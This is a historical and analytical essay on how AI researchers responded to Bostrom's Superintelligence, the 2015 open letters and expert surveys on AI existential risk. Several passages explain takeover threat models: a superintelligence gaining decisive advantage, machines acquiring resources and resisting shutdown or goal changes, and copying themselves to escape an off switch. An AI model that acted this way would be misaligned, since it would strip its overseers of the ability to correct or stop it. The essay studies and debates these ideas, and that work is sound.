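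The fear of a funding collapse came from experience. In a February 2015 interview with *IEEE Spectrum* (excerpted in the blog post *Brains, real and metaphorical*), LeCun blamed the AI winters on people who had claimed things they could not deliver. He had told Piatetsky a year earlier that every new wave in AI brought "unbounded optimism, irrational hype, and a backlash", and that deep learning might go the same way. Anyone who warns about superintelligence implies that AI could become extremely powerful. If the public expects this within a few years and it doesn't happen, the whole field may lose funding.

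That was a reasonable lesson to draw from the history, but both AI winters followed broken promises that AI would be useful, not warnings that it was dangerous. No AI winter followed the warnings of 2014 and 2015, and investment in AI has since grown enormously. The argument is also about the effects of speaking, not about whether AI is dangerous. A researcher who believed the danger was real could still share LeCun's fear of hype and say nothing in public because of it.

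## How the field received Superintelligence and the 2015 open letters

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Many of the sceptics' remarks over the following months were replies to the book, or to what Musk and Hawking had said about the same danger. In January 2015, researchers began signing an open letter about making AI "robust and beneficial", including LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni. The critical reviews and the signatures are conflicting evidence of whether the field accepted Bostrom's argument.

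### What the book claimed

Bostrom thought human-level AI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and that superintelligence might follow quickly. He considered a slow "takeoff" possible but a fast or medium one likelier. The first system to get far enough ahead could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to get its way across the world. In the passage that GiveWell quoted to sum up the danger, he combined this possibility with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis, which LeCun and Russell later debated on Facebook, is that machines with many different final goals would have reason to acquire resources and protect themselves. Bostrom concluded that, without a special effort to prevent it, the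 first superintelligence could easily cause human extinction. He spends much of the rest of the book looking for faults in proposed safeguards. He put no number on the chance of catastrophe, and wrote in the preface that he had probably made many mistakes.

### The Edge discussion

In November 2014 the website Edge, which publishes conversations among scientists and writers, ran *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited comments. Edge's editor, John Brockman, named Bostrom's book as part of the background, but Lanier (2014) did not mention it. He was answering Musk and Hawking, and he argued that people who had rejected traditional religion had rebuilt it around AI, with an end of days and an all-powerful being.

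Most of Lanier's essay is about the harm this belief does in the present. For instance, automatic translation relies on fresh examples that companies take every day from millions of human translators without paying them, though it looks like the work of an independent intelligence. This economic complaint is serious but has no bearing on Bostrom's argument. Lanier's only argument about catastrophe concerned cheap, 3D-printed drones that kill people. He thought it would not matter whether terrorists or an AI sent them, because "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", the device that acts on the physical world. He concluded that society should control dangerous devices and stop worrying about algorithms.

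Lanier's advice to worry about dangerous devices rather than intelligence would be good if people could list those devices in advance. Bostrom worried that a superintelligence would find harmful uses for things nobody had thought to list. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) compared Lanier's position to saying that humans rule the planet because of their actuators rather than their intelligence.

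Eighteen people commented on the essay, but only Brooks and Russell were AI researchers. The others included physicists, entrepreneurs and a geneticist. MIRI was not a neutral judge of their comments, but anyone can check the remarks it quoted against the book. The physicist Lee Smolin wrote that the people who worried about AI seemed to offer only "a prediction based on Moore's law", the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Bostrom did not argue this, and according to MIRI he expected human-level AI later than the leading AI scientists did. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", but this is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom's case depends on.

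Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, addressed the book's argument more directly. He asked what an AI would gain by making itself impossible for outsiders to alter. The question was fair, but the book had already answered it: if outsiders changed the AI's goals, they would stop it from achieving its present ones. Kelly also wrote that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI replied with the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated trading programs nearly bankrupted it before anyone could react.

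Russell complained in his comment that many contributors were answering bad arguments about Moore's law and spontaneous consciousness while ignoring better ones. He stated one of the better arguments mathematically. If a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often set the others to extreme values, because nothing in the objective limits them. For example, suppose a factory program has £100 to divide between making goods and cleaning waste water. If each pound spent on production makes one more item, and the objective counts only items, the best plan spends all £100 on production. A more capable program will find this plan faster, but its greater capability gives it no more reason to clean the water.

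GiveWell had asked senior computer scientists for good reasons not to prepare for AI risk and had attended a conference on the subject. It thought the Edge discussion broadly represented the objections it had heard. It found these objections largely unconvincing and agreed with Russell that many missed the main argument. The discussion's faults were therefore not due only to how few AI researchers took part.

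### Reviews that engaged with the argument

Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, had clearly read all of *Superintelligence*. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) called the book's opening chapters the best survey he had seen of possible routes to superintelligence, but found serious flaws in the rest.

Davis's first objection was that Bostrom treated intelligence as a single quantity that could keep growing. He wrote that Bostrom would call this a simplification, but that the prediction of a rapid takeoff depended on it. Making a machine bigger and faster does not obviously make it cleverer. If one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. This is true, but it understates the advantage of speed in a contest, where a machine that needs ten days to plan may lose to one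 that needs one.

Davis also doubted that more intelligence always brings much more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans control of the planet. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might no more control people than an elephant controls mice, despite the elephant's far bigger brain.

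Other critics attacked the same part of the book, and Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, collected several of their objections in a sympathetic review. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, explained that Bostrom modelled the growth of intelligence as effort divided by difficulty:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

"Optimisation power" is the effort that goes into improving the system, and "recalcitrance" is how hard it is to improve. At what Bostrom called the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of the effort. If effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and difficulty stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. But if difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, each doubling takes four times as long as the last. The same equation can therefore describe an intelligence explosion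 or slow growth, depending on an assumption about difficulty that nobody in 2014 could check.

Bengio had made a similar point to *Popular Science*, saying that AI might one day meet "a kind of wall" of growing complexity, which might also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, with "no one place to improve it", so one project was unlikely to get ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up. All three addressed a claim Bostrom had actually made. If they are right, his scenario of a single machine quickly taking over the world is less likely, and people would have more time to notice mistakes. But their objections do not weaken the two theses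 about goals, which also apply to a machine that improves slowly.

Davis's boldest criticism concerned goals. He thought teaching a machine ordinary human morality was "one of the easier problems facing AI". Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be a master of social manipulation, and Davis argued that it could not manipulate people well without understanding what they consider right and wrong. If it understood morality, he did not see why it would be hard to make it behave morally. He suggested choosing a group of admirable dead people, whose biographies the machine would have read, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would seriously disapprove of. They had to be dead so that the machine could not manipulate their opinions.

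Language models have since proved Davis right about understanding. They learn a great deal about human morality from ordinary text and can make a reasonable guess at what Abraham Lincoln would have thought of a plan. But a system that knows what people want will not necessarily act on it, as GiveWell stressed in its account of the paperclip factory. Davis's instruction works only if the machine adopts it as a goal and does not look for ways around it. Bostrom had posed the problem of how to achieve that, and researchers still have no reliable method.

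MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* accused Davis of inflating Bostrom's claims. MIRI was right about the wording, since Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite, that it would bring omnipotence, or that building an intelligent machine would be easy. But a reader who said they had little connection with MIRI or Bostrom's institute wrote in *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* that Davis "doesn't significantly misrepresent" the book. MIRI's correction also doesn't resolve Davis's doubts. Bostrom's argument did require a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat human opposition, and Davis questioned whether intelligence could bring that much power.

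Davis did not dismiss the danger either. He wanted every machine to have an off switch it could not block, and suggested hiding a small grenade inside it that people could set off remotely. This would work only if the machine had not copied itself to another computer. He also wrote that he had no objection to rules that would stop AI research "far short of human intelligence", although he thought they would not affect anyone's work in the foreseeable future. Davis was one of the book's sternest critics, but here he was willing to go further than Bostrom, who considered superintelligence part of humanity's future and looked for ways to make it safe.

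Brundage thought Bostrom had demolished the "null hypothesis" that people can ignore the future risks of AI for now. He complained that newspaper articles kept trying to refute the book by listing what current AI could not do, although Bostrom had argued for starting early even if highly intelligent machines were decades away. His main criticism was that the book discussed policy abstractly and offered few concrete proposals. Brundage worked on science policy, so his praise is not evidence that machine learning researchers were coming to agree with Bostrom.

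### The January 2015 letter

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, and Cambridge's CSER held a conference for AI researchers and people who worried about AI risk. According to CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities research centre, the conference was private and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it. The open letter followed within days. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January. By then more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when AAAI reprinted it in its magazine as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000.

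The letter is short and mild. Signers agreed that AI was progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, and they recommended more research, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not call for a ban or a pause. The letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", and the closest it comes to a warning is a mention of "potential pitfalls". It ends with its most specific claim, that there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today".

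The letter linked to a separate research priorities document that set out those directions. They ranged from the labour market and legal liability to the security of AI systems and ways to prove that a program meets its specification. Loss of control was one topic among many. The long-term section included the argument that a capable system has reason to avoid shutdown. A paragraph near the end, which GiveWell reproduced, discussed superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. It described research on these subjects as "potentially valuable" for keeping control in the long term, and attributed the idea to the AAAI panel of 2008–09 and Horvitz's hundred-year study at Stanford. It quoted the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and its view that more research would be valuable. It also said that researchers could "extend or critique" the work of groups such as MIRI.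 A sceptic could accept almost all of this, because the document invited people to study the danger without asserting that the danger was real.

The prominent signatories listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include LeCun, Hinton and Bengio. Etzioni signed too, a month after publishing an essay that mocked the fear of AI. Musk, Hawking, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's three founders also signed. The list also includes Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel, and Bill Hibbard, who had accused that panel of soothing the public. The Future of Life Institute (2016) said its checks on signatures included email verification and a review by staff.

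### What a signature shows

People who disagree this much can sign the same text only if it leaves out their disagreements. In August 2015 GiveWell wrote that it did not know to what extent signers saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control. Some had presumably read the linked document and supported everything in it. Others may have read only the letter, or signed because they cared about reliable software, fair hiring or jobs.

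Such a signature is weak evidence that a researcher favoured work on loss of control, because a signature is good evidence of a belief only if people without the belief would have refused to sign. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 of 100 machine learning researchers favour research on loss of control, and that the letter is so mild that 18 of them sign it, along with 56 of the other 80. Supporters then make up 18 of the 74 signers, or 24 per cent, hardly more than their 20 per cent share of the whole group. If the letter had instead been an explicit call for research on preventing a takeover by AI, and 16 of the supporters and only 8 of the others had signed, two-thirds of the signers would have been supporters.

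GiveWell thought it should take AI risk more seriously however signers had understood the letter. If they meant to support work on loss of control, experts were endorsing the cause. If they did not, their willingness to sign without a public disclaimer showed that they had not thought much about the question, and people well placed to examine the danger might be failing to do so. The second half of this argument is weaker, because experts' inattention doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. But it does make their calm less reassuring, and it means an outsider who funds research is less likely to duplicate existing work.

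The signers' other statements are better evidence of their views than the letter. In a comment quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, LeCun called an AI uprising "very unlikely and very far in the future", but wrote that "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He compared this to the ethics panels that biologists set up before genetic engineering became common. This went further than the talk mentioned earlier, in which he reportedly said that people should discuss the problem but not yet act. Bengio, as the previous section described, wanted people to discuss AI's long-term consequences but was more worried about other problems. Both men's signatures are consistent with these views but add little to them.

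The letter counts against one argument for dismissing AI risk, because everyone who signed it agreed that useful research could start at once. Ng denied this when he compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. Leaders of the field were also willing to sign alongside Yudkowsky, whose institute many academics had ignored, though the letter was worded so cautiously that signing it put little of their reputation at risk.

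The press made the letter sound bolder than it was. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* acknowledged in its text that signers were not asking for a ban. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control". The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* named the two most famous signers in its headline, though neither was an AI researcher. A researcher who had signed in support of reliable software could easily find the press grouping them with people who were alarmed about AI.

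### The July 2015 letter

FLI released its second letter of the year on 28 July, at an international AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control, such as armed drones that search for and kill people who fit a description. Signers argued that such weapons were feasible within years, not decades, and that an arms race would make them cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed before its release, including LeCun, Hassabis and Russell.

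This letter took a clear position, so a signature on it is much better evidence of what the signer believed. But it was about weapons that are dangerous when they do exactly what their owners want, while Bostrom feared a machine acting in ways nobody intended. A researcher could therefore support the ban and still think an AI takeover absurd. Bengio and Hinton, for example, both worried more about military uses of AI than about machines taking over.

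The letter also appealed to researchers' concern for their field's reputation. It compared them to chemists and biologists, most of whom don't want to build chemical or biological weapons, and warned that AI weapons could cause a public backlash against AI as a whole. Opposing these weapons was a way to protect the field's reputation, which many researchers thought talk of superintelligence damaged.

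Some reporters confused the letters. The technology site eTeknix described an appeal to the military by more than 1,000 experts, but gave it the title of the January letter and quoted from that letter, which does not mention the military. Mistakes like this could make support for a weapons ban look like agreement with Bostrom. They could also encourage readers to think that AI risk was about armed robots.

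### Who counted as an expert

While these letters were collecting signatures, journalists were telling readers that AI experts disagreed with Musk, Hawking and Gates. In January 2015, *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". It said that "genuine" AI researchers, the people who "grapple with making systems that work at all", were not worried. Fusion introduced its interview with Ng in much the same way. *Popular Science* relied heavily on LeCun and quoted Bengio, although both men, like Musk, signed the January letter.

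The press treated Horvitz similarly, reporting in headlines that he had declared there was nothing to fear from AI. In a longer interview with the American public radio network NPR, he admitted to "mixed feelings" about the singularity and said the stakes were high enough to justify work on the problem even if such an outcome was unlikely.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* in May 2015 as a reply to these articles. He recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in AI risk. Once Hawking, Musk and Gates had spoken up, the objection became that no real expert believed in it. So he listed some who did, including only senior professors and respected industry scientists in AI who had made several strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or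 extreme risk". Besides Turing and Good, he listed ten living researchers, including Russell, Legg, McAllester, Omohundro and Richard Sutton, co-author of the leading textbook on reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

The list refuted the claim that no AI expert took the idea seriously. It does not show how common the concern was, because Alexander had looked for believers, with help from people at MIRI and FLI. His criteria also did not distinguish between expecting superintelligence, as Bostrom did, and seeing it as a disaster to prevent. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, expected machines to overtake people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. Sutton wanted laws and institutions to make the transition go well, but accepted that "conventional humans will be less important".

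Alexander wrote that sceptics and believers both thought a few bright people should start on the problem, but that nobody should panic or ban AI research. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, agreed on FLI's website that there was "less controversy than one might expect". This account fits LeCun and Horvitz well but fits Ng poorly, since he had said he knew of no productive way to work on the problem. It also leaves out how much each side thought was at stake. Alexander saw a serious disagreement about whether people could safely wait until the danger was closer, and he doubted that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood the case for a sudden takeoff.

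Russell was the hardest person to dismiss as an outsider, because he had co-written the standard AI textbook. But one researcher who entered the field in those years recalled about a decade later that colleagues in deep learning had written Russell off as a "GOFAI" researcher. GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", was the approach based on logic and hand-written rules that machine learning had displaced. This is one person's recollection and does not show how common the view was.

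The charge misdescribed Russell's work. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng published an early and influential paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what someone wants by watching what they do. The charge was also irrelevant to Russell's argument, which did not depend on a particular kind of AI.

### Was this boundary work?

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to mark other activities as non-science by attributing certain qualities to science. In his account, they do this to win authority or resources, exclude rivals or protect their independence. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who presented science as practical and based on facts when his rivals were clergymen, but as theoretical and pursued for its own sake when they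 were engineers. Gieryn held that the boundary moves according to whom scientists want to keep out.

Preferring experts to celebrities is not boundary work in itself, because someone who has built AI systems knows more than Stephen Hawking did about how far they are from human abilities. The better test is whether people applied the same standard to both sides. If credentials mattered, Russell's warnings should have counted for a great deal, and reassurance from Pinker or Smolin for as little as Hawking's alarm.

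Some of the evidence fits Gieryn's account. The objection Alexander described changed each time somebody answered it, and when a leading AI researcher raised the alarm, some colleagues reportedly decided he did the wrong kind of AI. Some machine learning researchers dismissed Bostrom's book as philosophy, or complained that the public treated a philosopher as an authority on their field. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London who appears on Alexander's list, seems to have felt the boundary too. He wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity seriously since 2006, "at the risk of going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles". He wrote this at the time, whereas most testimony about stigma in the field came later. As a professor, he also had less to lose than a student.

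But Gieryn was writing about scientists, and journalists drew much of the line between "genuine" researchers and everyone else. Davis answered Bostrom's arguments in detail without mentioning his profession, and Bengio's objection about a wall of complexity was also aimed at the theory. The January letter fits Gieryn's idea least well. It linked to a document citing MIRI's work, yet AAAI printed it in its own magazine and several of the field's leaders signed it. If they were guarding a boundary, they had moved it far enough to include research on making AI do what people want, as long as no one had to explain why that research might matter for human survival.

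## What surveys show researchers believed

Ng, Etzioni and LeCun were three famous people in a field of thousands. Surveys give some idea of what the rest thought, although most recipients did not reply. Most machine learning researchers who replied to a 2016 survey agreed with Ng that other problems in AI were more valuable to work on for the time being. Only about one in ten thought the danger was not a real problem.

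### The 2012–13 survey

AI researchers have long disagreed about the danger of AI. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016) cited Michie's result in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reported their own larger survey.

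They had emailed a short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and asked when it would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing. They also told respondents to assume it would exist one day and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

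| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
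| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised their results as showing that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences the two men organised or hosted, many of them to discuss general AI or its risks. The most-cited authors, who most resemble the researchers journalists quoted, gave a 21 per cent chance to the two bad outcomes combined and 60 per cent to the two good ones.

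Even the 8 per cent figure for catastrophe should be read with care, because it is the mean of only 29 answers. If 28 people had said 5 per cent and one had said 92 per cent, the mean would also have been 8 per cent.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought the subject was confused would not reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". So Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied and pressed them by personal email to respond, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did, but two replies are too few to show what the other 69 silent members of that group thought.

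### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

Etzioni objected to Bostrom's use of such surveys and arranged one of his own. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honored for a long record of important work. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

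Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years" and 25 per cent chose "never", according to *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

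Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked about timing, not about a threat to humanity. He had declared anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that the fellows were not worried. Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell added that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore climate change. They also reported that more than half of the most-cited authors in the 2012–13 survey had put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 per cent or higher, so a few extreme answers did not produce that group's average.

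Dafoe and Russell were right that the poll could not support its headline, but its results on timing were still informative. More than nine in ten of these senior researchers thought superintelligence was at least 25 years away or impossible, which is close to what Brooks and Ng had been telling reporters. The 20 fellows who chose "never" rejected a premise of Bostrom's argument. Dafoe and Russell overreached too when they suggested that Etzioni could have written that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence "inevitable", because a fellow who thought it only likely still had to pick a date.

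In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended the poll as "unique data" and did not answer the objection that it had included no question about danger.

### The 2016 survey

By then Dafoe was helping to run a survey that did ask. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts led it, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans as their collaborators. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, and 352 (22 per cent) replied. These were working researchers during the deep learning boom, so the sample represents what the field believed much better than the earlier ones do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the survey's main forecasts.

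The forecasts varied with the wording of the question. Respondents on average gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2061 machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Among others, who were asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2136. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 75-year gap suggests that few respondents had a settled view.

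The questions about danger used an argument Russell had posted in a comment on Edge in 2014. Respondents read a summary, including the warning that a highly capable system delivers "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then rated the problem, and a separate question covered safety research in general. Scott Alexander published the answers on Slate Star Codex, where he disclosed that Grace was his girlfriend.

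| Question (2016) | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does this argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%; not important 19%; moderately important 31%; very important 34%; among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is it to work on this today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less 22%; less 41%; equally 28%; more 7%; much more 1.4% |
| How much should society prioritise AI safety research, compared with now? | Much less 5%; less 6%; about the same 41%; more 35%; much more 12% |

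Seventy per cent of respondents thought Russell had found a problem of at least moderate importance, and 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. These figures add up to 133 per cent, so if nearly everyone answered both questions, at least about a third must have held both opinions.

Alexander concluded that anyone who said real AI researchers did not believe in safety research was "now just empirically wrong". That is fair, but the third question defined safety research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks instead of improving what systems can do, so a respondent who worried only about self-driving cars could have asked for more of it.

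The team also asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were "due to misunderstandings of AI research". Grace (2017) reported that most of the 118 people who answered thought the concerns were largely due to misunderstandings. Seventy-four described these misunderstandings, and many wrote that current systems work only on narrow, well-specified tasks, that impressive demonstrations make them look more capable than they are, and that nobody knows how to build general AI.

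This is hard to interpret, although it looks like the dismissive view that journalists reported. Grace admitted that "people's concerns" covered both Russell's argument about objectives and reporters' fears of "killer sex robots". A researcher could think that Russell was right and the reporters were confused. Grace accepted that machine learning researchers probably knew better than she did how far off general AI was. But she suspected that many of them assumed nobody should worry about something decades away, and so thought that anyone who did worry must expect it soon.

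### The same questions in later years

In 2019 Zhang led a survey of authors from the same two conferences, and 524 of the 2,652 invited (20 per cent) took part. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that a strong majority wanted safety research to have priority. The median respondent gave a 2 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence. Zhang's team had reworded many of the 2016 questions, so differences between the two surveys' results may partly reflect the new wording.

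AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 with almost all the questions unchanged (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). It ran the survey again in October 2023, adding four more conferences and journals and paying each respondent $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared the three rounds.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
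| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| Wanted society to prioritise safety research more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

(Alexander's figures for 2016 add up to 47 per cent wanting more safety research, slightly below the 49 per cent that Grace and colleagues later gave.)

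Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but a gap that large would rarely arise by chance in samples of that size. The 2022 survey closed in early August, before ChatGPT came out and before Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public, so those events do not explain the rise. The median estimate of the danger did not change, so researchers seem to have become more supportive of safety work without coming to think catastrophe was more likely.

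They also took Russell's argument more seriously. In 2023, 54 per cent called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39 per cent in 2016. Most respondents still did not think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 55 per cent attributed concern about AI "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstanding, down from 59 per cent in 2022.

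The most quoted result of 2023 came from a more direct question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2022, 149 people had answered the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers from 2023 as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent. A minority of very high answers raised the mean.

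Forty-seven per cent of those asked this question gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. In a different group, asked about extinction or disempowerment through people's failure to control AI, 51 per cent did. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome itself. The difference is small enough to be chance, but people who had worked out their answers should have given clearly lower probabilities for the narrower question. The figures are better read as rough impressions than as estimates of risk.

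### What non-response could hide

More than half of the people sent each of these surveys did not respond, and they may have had different opinions from those who did. The 49 per cent of respondents who wanted more safety research in 2016, for example, were less than a quarter of the people contacted.

If, for simplicity, we apply the figure to all 352 people who replied, 172 wanted more safety research and 180 did not. Suppose the subject attracted those who wanted more, so that 27 per cent of them replied but only 18 per cent of everyone else did. The 172 would then represent about 638 people and the 180 about 996, which together make up the 1,634 who received the survey. The true share wanting more safety research would be 638 out of 1,634, or 39 per cent. If irritated sceptics had instead been more likely to reply by the same margin, the true share would have been about 59 per cent.

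Without any assumption about who replied, the survey shows only that between 11 and 89 per cent of the researchers contacted wanted more safety research. The lower figure assumes that none of the 1,282 people who did not reply wanted more, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did.

Self-selection can have a strong effect. In 2026 the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a version of the extinction question before the speakers began. Their mean answer was 50.5 per cent, three times the researchers' figure. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, but they also differed from AI researchers in other ways.

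Critics of the 2023 survey thought it had a similar but milder problem. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined to answer because many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and required him to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she did not know the senders. She suspected that more junior people were more likely to reply because they had fewer emails to answer. Some critics also distrusted AI Impacts because its funders included organisations worried about AI risk.

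Grace and colleagues had tried to limit the problem by describing the topic in their invitations only as the future of AI progress. They also compared samples of people who had and had not replied. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were about 30 per cent less likely than average to reply, which supports Mitchell's guess. But senior and junior respondents gave similar probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, so the shortage of senior people probably did not distort that figure much. Only 10 per cent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so people already committed to worrying about AI did not dominate the sample.

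These checks cannot rule out the possibility that researchers with similar backgrounds but different views responded at different rates. Dietterich's refusal is one example, and respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of disaster. It is reasonable to treat the headline figures as uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. With an error of that size, a reported half of the field might really be two-fifths, but the 11 per cent who denied in 2016 that Russell's problem was real would still be a minority.

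### How well researchers knew the argument

Survey percentages do not distinguish people who have considered an argument and rejected it from people meeting it for the first time. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 86 researchers (around 100, by a later count) who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the invitation did not mention risk. About 76 per cent of them had heard of AI safety, but 39 per cent had heard of "AI alignment". Most had never thought about what AI would be like in 50 years, and many told Gates that the question was very difficult.

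Gates then put two arguments to the researchers. Many agreed with the first, that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, partly because they saw small versions of this in their own work. They were much less willing to accept the second, that such systems would have reason to prevent people from switching them off. Some replied that nobody would design a system that way, and others said that people could always physically stop it. LeCun had made similar objections to Russell on Facebook, so his doubts were probably common in the field.

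Gates's results were interim and mostly did not include counts. The interviewer also argued back, which may have made the answers politer than they would have been on a written questionnaire. But the conversations suggest that many of the researchers had no position on AI risk when the interview began, because they had not thought about it.

Severin Field tried to measure this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (10 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind Russell's coffee robot, or had heard only the name. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI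 systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

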